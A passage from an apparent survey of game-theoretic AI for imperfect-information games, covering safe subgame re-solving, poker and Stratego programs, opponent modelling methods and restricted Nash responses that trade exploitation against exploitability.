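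Leaving out bet sizes can lead to even larger losses. If the opponent makes a bet that the abstraction lacks, the simplest response is to treat it as a similar bet that the abstraction includes. Ganzfried and Sandholm describe a pot of 5,000 chips in which the opponent bets 10,000 and the program treats the bet as 5,000. If the program calls, it will record a pot of 15,000 when the pot holds 25,000. In Brown and Sandholm's test, an opponent could win 1,465 per hand against a refined version of this method, about twice what a player would lose by folding every time.

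### Re-solving part of the game safely

One possible remedy is to wait until play reaches some part of the game, then solve that *subgame* in more detail. Chess programs have always done this, but in games with hidden information it can make the strategy worse, as Brown and Sandholm show with a game they call Coin Toss.

An agent can't always find its best strategy for a subgame by analyzing that subgame alone. Suppose a coin is tossed and only the opponent sees the result. The opponent can sell the coin, which is worth 0.50 on average for heads and −0.50 for tails, or play on. If it plays on, the agent guesses the side, and the opponent loses 1 if the guess is right and gains 1 if it is wrong. The agent's best strategy is to guess heads 25% of the time, which makes playing and selling worth the same to the opponent for either side of the coin. The game value is then 0. If the two sale prices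 were swapped, the agent should guess heads 75% of the time, even though the guessing subgame would be identical.

Suppose the agent's blueprint is poor: it guesses heads half the time, guesses tails a quarter of the time and otherwise forfeits, which also gives the opponent 1. The blueprint also has the opponent playing on with 3/4 of heads and 1/2 of tails. *Unsafe* re-solving treats those frequencies as correct. They imply a 60% chance of heads when the opponent plays on, so the agent always guesses heads. The opponent can then average 0.75 by selling every heads and playing on with every tails, whereas it could average at most 0.50 against the blueprint.

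An exact equilibrium blueprint wouldn't prevent this. Ganzfried and Sandholm give the example of rock-paper-scissors in which the second player chooses without seeing the first player's choice. If the second player assumes that the first plays uniformly at random, every reply has an expected payoff of 0, so a solver may return "always rock".

*Safe* re-solving adds a constraint. For each information set $I$ at which the opponent could enter the subgame, let $b(I)$ be the most it can expect from there on. The new strategy must satisfy

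$$b_{\text{new}}(I)\le b_{\text{blueprint}}(I)\quad\text{for every such } I.$$

Entering the subgame is then worth no more to the opponent than before, so its best payoff in the whole game can't rise. To enforce the constraint, the solver lets the opponent choose, just before the subgame, between entering it and stopping with a payoff of $b_{\text{blueprint}}(I)$. In Coin Toss, the payoff for stopping is 0 with heads and 0.50 with tails. If the agent always guessed heads, an opponent with tails would enter and get 1 instead of 0.50, so the solver looks for a better strategy.

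The blueprint always meets the constraint, so the simplest version may return it unchanged, including its forfeits. *Maxmargin* solving maximizes the smallest improvement across all entry points. *Reach* solving also takes into account what the opponent gave up to reach that point. An opponent with heads could have sold it for 0.50, so the agent can safely let playing heads be worth 0.50 to the opponent and defend better against tails.

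| Agent's strategy if the opponent plays on | Probability of guessing heads | Opponent's best average |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint | 1/2 (forfeits 1/4) | 0.50 |
| Unsafe | 1 | 0.75 |
| Maxmargin | 5/8 | 0.375 |
| Reach | 1/4 | 0 |

The last row assumes that selling is still worth 0.50. If the agent will also re-solve what happens after a sale, it has to use a cautious estimate of that value, and it can't count the full 0.50 in several subgames at once.

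In Brown and Sandholm's poker tests, unsafe solving usually did well. With 200 groups, it cut exploitability from 284 to 66, more than the strictly safe methods did. But with 30,000 groups, it raised exploitability from 41 to 397, while Maxmargin lowered it to 19.5. A variant of Reach achieved the lowest figure, 8.8, by setting the exit payments to estimates of what the opponent would earn if both sides played well. It has no strict guarantee because its safety depends on how good those estimates are. The same approach also lets a program work out a reply to an unexpected bet, which reduced the loss from missing bet sizes from 1,465 to 119.

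The solver can probably be improved as well. *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) finds that the game with the added choice can have several equilibria of equal value that perform very differently in the full game. Picking the right kind of equilibrium reduced exploitability by more than half in some tests.

### From limit hold'em to Stratego

Poker programs developed alongside these methods. In 2003 Billings and colleagues used sequence-form linear programmes on simplified versions of two-player limit hold'em to build the first competitive program. In January 2015 Bowling and colleagues announced that they had essentially solved the full game.

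"Heads-up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved" describes Cepheus, a program whose strategy was computed by running CFR+ for 1,579 rounds on 200 computers. The run took 68.5 days, 900 core-years of computation and 10.9 terabytes of disk space. Cepheus has an exploitability of 0.986 thousandths of a big blind per game, just under the paper's threshold of 1 thousandth. At that threshold, a perfect adversary who played 200 hands an hour, 12 hours a day, for 70 years would still have about a 1-in-20 chance of finishing behind. The computation also showed that the dealer has an advantage of between 87.7 and 89.7 thousandths of a big blind per game.

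No-limit hold'em, in which players choose their bet sizes, has about $10^{161}$ decision points, too many for any computer to store a table with an entry for each. DeepStack, published in *Science* in 2017, and Brown and Sandholm's Libratus both beat professionals at the two-player game by re-solving during play. Libratus followed a blueprint for the first two betting rounds, then re-solved the rest of the hand after every bet its opponent made. In January 2017 it played four top specialists over 20 days and 120,000 hands, and won by 147 thousandths of a big blind per hand. That is strong evidence of skill, but unlike Cepheus's 0.986, it puts no limit on what a better opponent could win.

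In Fog of War chess, players see only part of the board. The re-solving methods used in poker must list every position that matters when each player reasons about what the other knows. Two-player hold'em has at most about 1.6 million of these positions, while Fog of War chess can have $10^{18}$. Zhang and Sandholm (2025), in *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games*, avoid listing them all by dropping positions that matter only for long chains of "I think that you think" reasoning. Their program, Obscuro, plays better than the best humans, though they say the shortcut isn't always sound in theory.

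Stratego hides far more information than hold'em, since each side secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over $10^{33}$ possible ways, while a hold'em player has one of 1,326 hands. In *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) trained a program called Ataraxos by self-play for a few thousand dollars. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated player in the game's history, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. Niemeijer knew that the program wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. His failure to find a reliable one is stronger evidence of the program's safety than an ordinary match would be, but one person's search over 20 games is much weaker evidence than a calculated worst case. Nobody can run the exact best-response calculation that certified Cepheus on games this large.

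### What the guarantee costs

The first drawback is the amount of computation required. Computing Cepheus took 900 core-years for a single set of rules, and the resulting strategy is of little use if the payoffs change. Self-play and re-solving require much less computation, but they give up some or all of the certified guarantee.

The second is the money left on the table against weak opponents, as with the biased rock-paper-scissors player. In poker it can be a large amount. Bowling and colleagues matched Cepheus against older programs and compared its winnings with those of a best response to each:

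| Opponent | Cepheus wins | A best response wins |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2007 | 27.4 | 298.1 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 440.8 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106.0 |

Cepheus won about 4% of the most it could have won against the 2009 program, whose designers had solved their abstraction in separate fragments, without a safety constraint. The 2009 program was much more exploitable than the 2007 version but lost less to Cepheus.

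Human players made bigger mistakes of the kind that a safe strategy profits from automatically. Among visitors to the Cepheus website who had played at least 500 games, the weakest fifth lost 225 per game and the strongest fifth lost 87. Professionals commonly hope to win about 50 per game from a weaker opponent, so safe play can be quite profitable. Also, no real agent should expect to reach the best-response figures, since they assume complete knowledge of the opponent's strategy before the first hand.

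## Building a model of the opponent

To win more from a weak opponent than safe play would, an agent has to estimate the opponent's strategy from a record of play. This estimate is called an *opponent model*. The record is often short and usually leaves out some of what the opponent knew when it acted.

### Counting actions

The simplest way to model an opponent is to assume that they will keep playing each action as often as they have so far. In *fictitious play*, which George Brown proposed in 1951, the agent plays a best response to those frequencies. Early predictions depend too heavily on a few observations. For example, if the opponent throws rock in the first round of rock-paper-scissors, the agent then predicts that they will throw rock every time.

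A *Dirichlet prior* corrects this by adding imaginary observations to the real ones. Ganzfried and Sun (2016), in *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games*, describe the standard update. The agent starts with a number $\alpha_i$ for each action, and after seeing action $i$ a total of $n_i$ times, it predicts that action with probability

$$\hat y_i=\frac{\alpha_i+n_i}{\sum_k(\alpha_k+n_k)}.$$

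Suppose the agent starts with a prior count of 2 for each action in rock-paper-scissors, then sees the opponent play rock six times, paper twice and scissors twice. The totals are 8, 4 and 4, so it predicts rock with probability 0.5 and the others with probability 0.25 each. The raw frequencies are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Paper is the best response either way, but with the prior the agent expects to win 0.25 a round instead of 0.4. After a thousand rounds the prior would hardly matter.

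The Dirichlet distribution covers every mixed strategy the opponent might have, but the agent only needs the average strategy to choose its next action. Ganzfried and Sun prove that a strategy has the same expected payoff against a probability distribution over opponents as against the average opponent. For example, in a single round of rock-paper-scissors, an opponent who is equally likely to be an "always rock" or an "always scissors" player is no different from one who tosses a coin between rock and scissors. The agent needs the full distribution again after the round, because a single throw shows which of the two players it is facing.

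Small errors in the model do little harm. If each probability in rock-paper-scissors is off by less than 0.01, the predicted payoff of any strategy is off by less than 0.03. A best response to the model then earns within 0.06 of the best possible payoff.

The agent also has to decide what the counts should depend on. If it keeps separate counts for each previous move, it can detect the opponent that cycles through rock, paper and scissors almost at once, whereas with a plain count it would miss the pattern. But the number of counts grows quickly as the agent looks further back. Each round of rock-paper-scissors has nine possible pairs of moves, so an agent that looks back three rounds needs 729 sets of counts, most of which would stay empty in a match of a few hundred rounds. One method that Albrecht and Stone describe keeps counts for several memory lengths and uses the shortest that predicts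 about as well as the longest.

In a large game, nearly all the counts of the opponent's actions are small, so the estimates depend mostly on the prior. *Game Theory-Based Opponent Modeling in Large Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2011) uses an equilibrium strategy as the prior. In each betting situation, the program adds five imaginary hands, played at the equilibrium frequencies, to the hands it has seen. If equilibrium play raises half the time and the opponent has raised in three hands out of ten, the estimate is (0.5 × 5 + 3)/15, or about 37%.

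This shows how often the opponent raises, but not with which cards. To estimate the cards, the program starts with the hands that equilibrium play would raise and removes the weakest until the raising frequency matches the opponent's. The guess is cautious because it assumes the opponent raises with its best hands.

Ganzfried and Sandholm tested the program at limit hold'em in matches of 3,000 hands. It played an equilibrium strategy for the first 1,000, then updated its model and best response every 50 hands. The table shows winnings in thousandths of a big blind per hand, averaged over the whole match.

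| Opponent | Equilibrium strategy only | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 646 | 719 |
| Always raises | 791 | 1,391 |
| GUS2 | 636 | 807 |
| Dr. Sahbak | 665 | 1,156 |
| Tommybot | 552 | 1,054 |

The last three were real competition entries, chosen because they had done badly. Ganzfried and Sandholm warn that strong opponents might exploit the program, and suggest using the model only when the agent is already winning comfortably.

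### What the agent doesn't see

Counting becomes harder when the opponent acts on private information. Ganzfried and Sun give a small poker game as an example. The opponent gets a king or a jack with equal probability and bets either $10 or $1. The agent always holds a queen and can call or fold. If it folds, it never sees the opponent's card, so it doesn't know whether to add the bet to the count for kings or the count for jacks.

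Suppose the agent has folded to every bet and 60% of the bets were big. The opponent may be betting big with every king and 20% of its jacks, or with every jack and 20% of its kings. In the first case calling a big bet loses about $7.33 on average, and in the second it wins about $7.33, while folding always loses $1. More folds wouldn't help the agent tell these cases apart, but a few calls probably would.

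An agent's own play affects what it can learn about its opponent, so a safe strategy can be a poor way to gather data. In Kuhn poker, the first player has many equilibrium strategies, which differ in how often they bet with a king. All of them guarantee the same −1/18 per hand on average. At one extreme, the player never bets, so it never finds out how often the opponent calls. Hoehn, Southey and colleagues (2005), in *Effective Short-Term Opponent Exploitation in Simplified Poker*, found that the agent learned faster when it used equilibrium strategies that bet with more than about 70% of kings.

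Ganzfried and Sandholm's program ran into this problem against the opponent that always raises. Six hands after it began using its model, it held a very weak hand and raised on the last betting round. It had rarely made that play while following its equilibrium strategy, so it had little data on how the opponent would respond. It fell back on the prior, in which weak hands fold. But this opponent never folded, and the program lost a lot of money on the hand. Its win rate fell for several hundred hands before it began to rise.

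### Beliefs over a list of types

An agent can learn faster if it already has some idea of the players it might meet. In *type-based reasoning* it starts from a prior $\pi(\theta)$ over a list of types, each a complete strategy, and updates the probabilities after seeing actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$:

$$\Pr(\theta\mid a_1,\dots,a_t)\;\propto\;\pi(\theta)\prod_{s=1}^{t}y_\theta(a_s).$$

Suppose an opponent in rock-paper-scissors is equally likely to be one of two types. One plays uniformly, and the other plays rock with probability 0.5 and paper and scissors with probability 0.25 each. The opponent then plays rock, rock and paper. The type that favours rock would do this with probability 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.0625, and the uniform type with probability 1/27, or about 0.037. After these three rounds, the probability that the agent is facing the type that favours rock has risen from 50% to 63%.

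The benefit is greater in a larger game, because each type specifies what the opponent would do in every situation. The agent can therefore use a few hands to learn something about situations it has never reached. Albrecht and Stone note that a type can even be a program whose inner workings the agent doesn't know, as long as it supplies action probabilities.

However, the true strategy may not be on the list, and Albrecht and Stone point out that the agent can't tell this from its beliefs alone, because they always add up to 1, however badly every type fits. Suppose the list contains a rock-lover and a paper-lover, who both throw scissors a quarter of the time, and the opponent always throws scissors. An agent that starts by giving each type 50% will still do so after 20 rounds, even though either type would throw 20 scissors in a row with a probability of about one in a trillion. To notice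 the problem, the agent has to check how well each type predicts the opponent's moves, instead of only comparing the types with each other. It can do this during play with sequential tests, which a later section describes.

### Finding the true strategy in the long run

If the opponent never changes its strategy, a method should presumably learn that strategy eventually. Ganzfried (2025), in *Consistent Opponent Modeling in Imperfect-Information Games*, calls a method *consistent* if its model approaches the true strategy as the number of rounds grows. He shows that *Bayesian best response*, a successful method in earlier poker research, isn't consistent. Before the match, it draws a small number of strategies from the prior to serve as types. It then responds to the average of these strategies, weighted by their current probabilities.

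A model that averages sampled strategies can fail if no average of them matches the opponent. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, if the sampled strategies play rock 50%, 30% and 20% of the time, the model can never match an opponent who plays it 80% of the time.

The other reason is less obvious. Take a uniform opponent and these three samples:

| Sample | Rock | Paper | Scissors |
|---|---|---|---|
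| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The average of the three samples is uniform, but the method assumes that a single sample explains the whole record, so it favours the one that fits best. Each time the opponent throws one rock, one paper and one scissors, the likelihoods of samples 1, 2 and 3 are multiplied by 0.032, 0.018 and 0.030. After 300 rounds with equal counts, sample 1 is over 600 times as probable as sample 3, and the model is close to sample 1. The agent then plays scissors, with expected winnings of 0.2 a round under the model, but wins 0 on average.

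Ganzfried's own method, *full maximum a posteriori* estimation (FMAP), looks for the most probable strategy among all possible ones. It uses the sequence form, in which a variable $y_j$ is the probability that the opponent's own choices follow sequence $j$. If a hand ends with the cards hidden, the method adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that could have produced what the agent saw. It maximises

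$$\sum_i(\alpha_i-1)\log y_i+\sum_t\log\Big(\sum_{j\in O_t}q_j\,y_j\Big),$$

where $O_t$ is the set of sequences compatible with hand $t$ and $q_j$ accounts for the chance of each deal. If every $\alpha_i$ is at least 1, the function has no false peaks, so a standard solver can climb to the top.

FMAP is consistent under three conditions: the prior must not rule out the true strategy, different strategies must produce different observations, and play must keep returning to every situation where the agent wants to estimate the opponent's behavior. An agent that exploits its model may stop visiting some of these situations, and then the consistency result no longer holds.

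Ganzfried tested the method as the first player in Kuhn poker against 100 random opponents, for 3,000 hands each. By the end, FMAP was earning 0.573 chips a hand and Bayesian best response with ten samples was earning 0.557. A best response to the true strategy would earn 0.576, and the best equilibrium strategy for each opponent would earn 0.173. So most of the gain came from having any reasonable model, and consistency added little. The test also favored the methods, because the opponents were drawn from the methods' own prior.

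### With a library and without one

*Scalable Opponent Strategy Estimation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Nguyen, Seo and Wang, 2026) offers two estimators for larger games, one that uses a list of types and one that doesn't.

*Strategy Library Mixture Estimation* (SLME) assumes that the opponent picks a strategy from a library at the start of each play, with fixed probabilities, and it estimates those probabilities. It starts by giving every strategy equal weight. For each observation, it calculates the probability that each strategy produced it, then averages these probabilities over the record to get the new weights. With the three samples above, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2 after a rock, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 after a paper, and 0.4, 0.1 and 0.5 after a scissors. If the opponent throws each equally often, the average is 1/3 for every sample. The weights therefore stay at their correct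 values, whereas Bayesian best response drifts away from them.

*Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction* (OISR) needs no library. Like FMAP, it searches for the most probable strategy, but it estimates the opponent's behaviour only in situations that could have occurred in the hands seen so far. It keeps the prior everywhere else, which gives the same answer with much less computation.

Nguyen and colleagues don't require the agent to be able to tell every pair of strategies apart. Two opponent strategies are *observationally equivalent* if the agent would see the same things with the same probabilities however it played. Since the agent sees its own payoff, equivalent strategies have the same best responses, so confusing them doesn't lower its payoff. The two big-bet patterns in the king-and-jack game are not equivalent, because an agent that called would see the difference.

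Both estimators approach a strategy equivalent to the opponent's true strategy if that strategy is fixed and the agent keeps trying all its own lines of play. For SLME, the opponent's strategy must also be equivalent to some mixture of the strategies in the library.

The experiments used Leduc poker, with 468 information sets per player, and two versions of a bargaining game in which neither player knows how much the other values the items. Regret was scaled so that 0 is a perfect response and 1 is what an agent gets by assuming that the opponent acts at random. When the library could represent the opponent, SLME's regret fell below 0.01 with one observed play per information set, or 468 hands of Leduc. The library-free methods didn't reach that level with 100 times as many observed plays.

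If the opponent was outside the library, SLME and Bayesian best response did about as badly as assuming a random opponent, or worse, however much data they had. OISR got down to between 0.02 and 0.06, but it used 100 plays per information set, which is 46,800 hands of Leduc. FMAP had similar accuracy in the two smaller games, but OISR was on average 269 times faster when the agent moved first and 32 times faster when it moved second. In the larger bargaining game, some FMAP runs hadn't finished after six days.

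These tests used data collected by an agent playing at random and did not count what it lost by playing that way. Nguyen and colleagues also had the agent learn during 4,680 hands of Leduc while playing a best response to its current model. Against opponents outside the library, OISR's average regret was 0.49. Forcing the agent to act at random 10% of the time met the theorem's exploration condition but raised average regret to 1.4. The theorem's guarantee concerns the long run, and this match was too short for the benefits of the extra exploration to outweigh the losses it caused.

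### Estimating the responses instead

An agent may not need to know the opponent's strategy. In *Online Implicit Agent Modelling*, Bard, Johanson and colleagues (2013) prepare a few responses in advance and estimate only how much each would earn against the current opponent. This requires one estimate per response, however large the game is.

They built responses to 13 programs from the 2010 computer poker competition, limiting each response's exploitability to roughly 0.1 big blinds per hand. They also built imitations of those programs. They then selected four of the responses one at a time, each time adding the one that would most improve the total winnings against the imitations.

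During a match, the agent plays a mixture of the four responses and shifts weight towards those that seem to be doing well. It can learn about all four from every hand. If the mixture raises with probability 0.2 and one response would have raised with probability 0.6, a hand in which the agent raised counts three times as much when estimating how well that response does. This only works if the agent sometimes takes every action that any of the responses would take, so each response keeps a weight of at least 2%. The agent also works out what it would have won with other cards. It can do this because the opponent couldn't see its cards and so would have acted the same way.

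Against imitations of the four programs that its responses targeted, the agent won 733 thousandths of a big blind per hand. The best single response won 606, and an equilibrium strategy won 369. Bard and colleagues then ran the agent against the 2011 competition's entrants, for whom it had no tailored responses. It would have won the event with 317, ahead of the actual winner's 277. Their original entry had come third with 224. An agent with all 13 responses scored only 290, probably because it spent more hands trying responses that added little.

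Against a fixed opponent, the agent can't do better than the best response in its portfolio. If none of the responses suits the opponent, more data won't help.

### How much data a model needs

Hoehn and colleagues studied the question in about the easiest setting possible, where the agent plays first in Kuhn poker against a fixed opponent that makes no obvious mistakes. The only unknowns are the probabilities that the opponent bluffs with a jack and that it calls with a queen. The possible pairs of probabilities fall into six regions, each with a single best pure strategy, so the agent needs to identify only the region.

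The agent still took about 200 hands to come close to the most it could win from a typical opponent, and several hundred against most others. It learned slowly because it could test each probability in only a quarter of the hands, even while using a strategy designed to force showdowns and test both equally. By a rough calculation, 50 hands give about 12 observations of each probability, with a 95% margin of error of up to 28 percentage points. After 200 hands, the margin is still up to 14 points.

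Switching from learning to exploiting after about 50 hands was close to the best choice in matches of 100, 200 or 400 hands, and it usually beat playing an equilibrium strategy throughout. Weak priors, equivalent to two imaginary observations, did better than strong priors, equivalent to 20, even when the weak prior pointed in the wrong direction. But the strong priors were all some way from the opponent's true strategy, so the test doesn't show that a strong and accurate prior would hurt.

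A match against a person lasts at most a few hundred hands. Even in a game as small as Leduc, that is far too few to estimate the opponent's whole strategy, though it is enough for an agent whose library happens to cover the opponent.

### Knowing the opponent and responding well

A wrong model can still lead to the right action. If the opponent throws rock 80% of the time and the agent's model puts it at 50%, the agent plays paper either way. An agent can also do badly by responding only to the opponent's most likely type. Suppose the firm deciding whether to share its design or keep it in-house has a partner that is hostile with probability 60%. Keeping the design in-house is the best reply to a hostile partner, but it earns only 1.4 on average, while sharing earns 4.

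Kalanther, Bharvirkar and colleagues (2026), in *Orchestrating Level-K Policies Against Unknown Opponents in Partially-Observable Dynamic Games*, ran tests with *level-k* opponents. A level-0 player follows a simple fixed behaviour, a level-1 player responds as well as it can to level 0, a level-2 player to level 1, and so on. The usual approach is to estimate the opponent's level and play one level higher.

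Kalanther and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a response in a game where two pursuers try to catch an evader on a 25-by-25 grid with buildings that block the view. The evader could be at any level from 0 to 8, and the pursuers had nine prepared responses, one for each level. At every step, a *classifier* guessed the level from what the pursuers had seen and used the matching response. A *selector* had the same nine responses but learned which to choose from the reward that followed.

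The selector earned 11.2% more than a classifier trained on games it played itself, and 19.8% more than one trained on recorded games. Late in the game, the selector picked the response that matched the evader's true level no more often than random choice would. When used from the start, each response won on average 32% more often than the others against the evader it matched, so the choice of response mattered.

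The problem was partly that the pursuers had already been moving, and a response trained from the starting positions may be a poor choice after they have spent 20 steps following other plans. To check this, the experimenters revealed the true level partway through and had the pursuers switch to the matching response. The later they revealed it, the worse the pursuers did. After a long enough delay, the pursuers did worse than the selector, which was never given the level.

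Even a good prediction of the opponent may help little. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) had two agents compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid, each seeing only nearby cells. They trained one agent, with and without a model that predicted where its opponent was heading, against a "greedy" opponent that went for the nearest food. The table shows how many more of the seven pieces of food the agent collected with the model than without it, on a map where the food was spread out and with settings under which both versions trained well.

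| Opponent | Agent sees 2 cells | Agent sees 5 cells |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy forager | +0.64 ± 0.20 | +0.41 ± 0.07 |
| Forager that picks food at random | +0.31 ± 0.31 | +0.52 ± 0.10 |
| Tracker that contests the agent's food | +0.12 ± 0.39 | +0.02 ± 0.09 |

The model helped against foragers, whose destinations the agent couldn't otherwise know. It hardly helped against the tracker, which pursued whatever the agent was pursuing. It also made little difference on a map with food packed into the centre, where an agent that lost one piece could find another nearby.

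Petran and Edelkamp then blanked out the predictions after training. Against the greedy forager, with a view of two cells, the advantage of 0.64 became a deficit of 0.47, which shows that this agent was using its predictions. With a different training setting, under which the version without a model often failed to learn properly, much of the advantage remained after blanking, so the model had mainly made training more stable. A map of where the agent believed the food and the opponent to be, which is simpler than a model, provided some of the same benefit. When both versions kept such a map, the model's average advantage against the greedy forager with the wider view fell from 0.96 to 0.04. The experiments were small, with three training runs per setting, and the ± figures (standard deviations across runs) are sometimes as large as the effect.

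### Opponents that change or mislead

All the long-run guarantees above assume that the opponent's strategy stays fixed. Suppose the opponent plays rock for 100 rounds and scissors from then on. An agent that responds to plain counts of past moves will keep playing paper, and losing, for about 50 more rounds.

One remedy, which Albrecht and Stone report from work on poker, is to give recent observations more weight. If each observation loses 10% of its weight every round, the agent stops playing paper after four losses. But the total weight of its past observations then never exceeds that of ten new ones, so it will often see a bias in an opponent who is playing uniformly. The record also looks different after a change in the opponent's strategy than it does with a bad list of types. After a change, a model that had predicted well suddenly predicts badly, whereas with a bad list it may never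 have predicted well.

An opponent may also change strategy deliberately after teaching the agent a false pattern. Ganzfried and Sandholm call this the "get-taught-and-exploited" problem. In rock-paper-scissors, if the agent plays uniformly at random for 100 rounds while it gathers data, an opponent who always plays rock breaks even on average. When the agent switches to paper, the opponent switches to scissors and wins the next 50 rounds. If the agent had played paper from the second round, the opponent would have lost 99 rounds while teaching the same pattern. A cautious learning period protects the agent while it lasts, but it also lets the opponent set up the deception with little expected loss.

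Losses that begin soon after the agent starts to exploit its model are the typical sign of deception, but they don't prove it. An honest opponent may notice that it is losing and adjust. Ganzfried and Sun describe another innocent case, in which a player gets poor cards for a while, realises that it must look timid, and starts to bet more aggressively. The agent would see much the same record in all three cases, and would lose money in each if it had staked too much on the old model.

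## Responding to an opponent model that may be wrong

A best response to a model can lose badly when the model is wrong. In *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (2007), Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling tested this with programs that play limit hold'em. They watched each of seven programs play, typically for 5 million hands, built a model from how often it took each action, and computed a best response to that model in a simplified version of the game. They then played each response against all seven programs and against CFR5, a near-equilibrium player. They measured winnings in *millibets* per hand. A millibet is a thousandth of a small bet, which is the fixed bet in the first two betting rounds and equals the big blind.

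The response to A60, one of the worst programs in the test, won 2,170 millibets a hand against it, while CFR5 won only 93. But the same response lost to all seven other programs, by between 305 and 701 a hand. A60 also beat the best responses to the other six programs, by between 48 and 557 a hand.

A nearly correct model did better, though not as well as a correct one. S1239 and S1399 came from the same method and differed only in how long it had run. The response to S1399 won 75 a hand from S1239, while the response built for S1239 itself won 106.

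A stronger opponent doesn't make a best response any safer. In Li and Huang's tests on Leduc poker, the best response to the opponent closest to equilibrium was the most exploitable, at 3.01 chips a hand. When an opponent plays almost perfectly, many actions earn nearly the same against it. A best response puts all its probability on whichever action is slightly ahead, so the agent takes a large risk for a small gain.

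### Getting more for the same risk

The simplest way to limit the risk is to use the best response only some of the time. Against the rock-paper-scissors opponent who plays rock 50% of the time and paper and scissors 25% each, the best response is paper. An agent that plays paper with probability ε and otherwise plays uniformly at random gains 0.25ε a round on average. If the opponent switches to always playing scissors, the agent loses ε a round on average, so its exploitability is ε.

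It can do twice as well for the same risk. Let $x_R$, $x_P$ and $x_S$ be the agent's probabilities. It earns $x_P-x_S$ against rock, $x_S-x_R$ against paper and $x_R-x_P$ against scissors. Its average against the model is therefore

$$0.5(x_P-x_S)+0.25(x_S-x_R)+0.25(x_R-x_P)=0.25(x_P-x_S).$$

To keep exploitability within ε, the agent must not lose more than ε to paper or to scissors, so $x_R-x_S\le\varepsilon$ and $x_P-x_R\le\varepsilon$. Adding these gives $x_P-x_S\le 2\varepsilon$, so no strategy within the limit can gain more than 0.5ε against the model. Playing rock with probability 1/3, paper with 1/3 + ε and scissors with 1/3 − ε gains exactly 0.5ε. This strategy is the *ε-safe best response*, the one that earns the most against the model while keeping exploitability at most ε.

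Simple mixing takes probability equally from rock and scissors to play paper more often. The ε-safe best response takes it only from scissors, because scissors is the agent's worst action against this opponent and rock protects the agent if the opponent switches to scissors.

At ε = 1/3 the agent no longer plays scissors. Beyond that point it has to replace rock with paper, and its gain rises more slowly, as 0.125(1 + ε).

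| Exploitability | Gain from mixing | Gain from the ε-safe best response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.05 |
| 1/3 | 0.083 | 0.167 |
| 0.6 | 0.15 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The first third of the risk brings two thirds of the gain. The curve is *concave*, meaning that it rises steeply and then flattens, which makes a modest amount of risk worthwhile.

### Restricted Nash response

Computing ε-safe best responses directly was too slow for poker, so Johanson and colleagues solved a modified game. Before each hand, a chance move hidden from the agent forces the opponent to follow the model with probability $p$ and otherwise lets it play freely. The agent's equilibrium strategy in this game is the *restricted Nash response*. At $p=0$ it is an ordinary equilibrium strategy, and at $p=1$ it is a best response to the model. Existing methods such as CFR need little change to solve the modified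 game, and each response took less than a day to compute on one processor.

When the opponent is free, it does whatever costs the agent most. If $G(x)$ is the agent's exploitation gain against the model and $E(x)$ is its exploitability, the agent is therefore solving

$$\max_x\; p\,G(x)-(1-p)\,E(x).$$

Johanson and colleagues proved that every restricted Nash response is also an ε-safe best response for some ε. Suppose the response has exploitability ε. If another strategy had a larger gain and no more exploitability, it would score higher on the formula, so the response could not have been the maximum.

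The formula also limits the risk. An equilibrium strategy has no exploitability and gains at least 0, so the maximum can't be negative. It follows that

$$E(x)\le \frac{p}{1-p}\,G(x).$$

At $p=0.5$, for example, the agent never risks more than it stands to gain if the model is right.

In the rock-paper-scissors example, the agent should accept more exploitability as long as each extra unit adds more than $(1-p)/p$ to its gain. It plays uniformly if $p$ is below 2/3. Between 2/3 and 8/9 it plays rock with probability 1/3 and paper with probability 2/3, and above 8/9 it always plays paper. In a small game, $p$ therefore gives only coarse control over exploitability. An agent that wants an exploitability of 0.1 can get it only at $p=2/3$, where a range of strategies is equally good.

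For the poker tests, Johanson and colleagues chose $p$ to give each response an exploitability of about 100 millibets in the simplified game. The table compares three ways of playing against A60 and the rest of the field.

| Strategy | Against A60 | Average against all eight | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | 2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Restricted response to A60 | 582 | 78 | −45 |
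| CFR5 | 93 | 56 | 0 |

The restricted response won almost three quarters less from A60 than the best response did, but still six times as much as CFR5 did. This gap between the restricted and best responses was smaller against opponents with subtler faults. The restricted response to S1399 won 112 from it, compared with 118 for the best response, and won 105 from the similar S1239.

A program that uses restricted responses still needs to identify its opponent, because three of the seven responses did worse than CFR5 on average over the whole field. But restricted responses are useful as a set to choose from. Johanson and colleagues gave a program four of them and let it choose among them based on its results during a match. It won more than CFR5 did against two competition programs that nobody had modelled, while a program that chose among four best responses did poorly against the same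 two.

Li and Huang found a similarly concave curve in Leduc. Against an opponent who called far too often, a restricted response with $p=0.5$ achieved 46% of the best response's gain at 6% of its exploitability. Against a milder opponent, low-risk responses gained almost nothing. They also compared restricted responses with simple mixing, using models learned during 800-hand matches against 24 opponents. The gains below are in chips per hand late in the match, and the last column gives the exploitability of the most exploitable strategy each method used.

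| Method | Average gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Best response to the true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Restricted response, $p=0.5$ | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, $p$ adjusted to keep exploitability within 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |

Mixing earned slightly more, but at about 14 times the exploitability.

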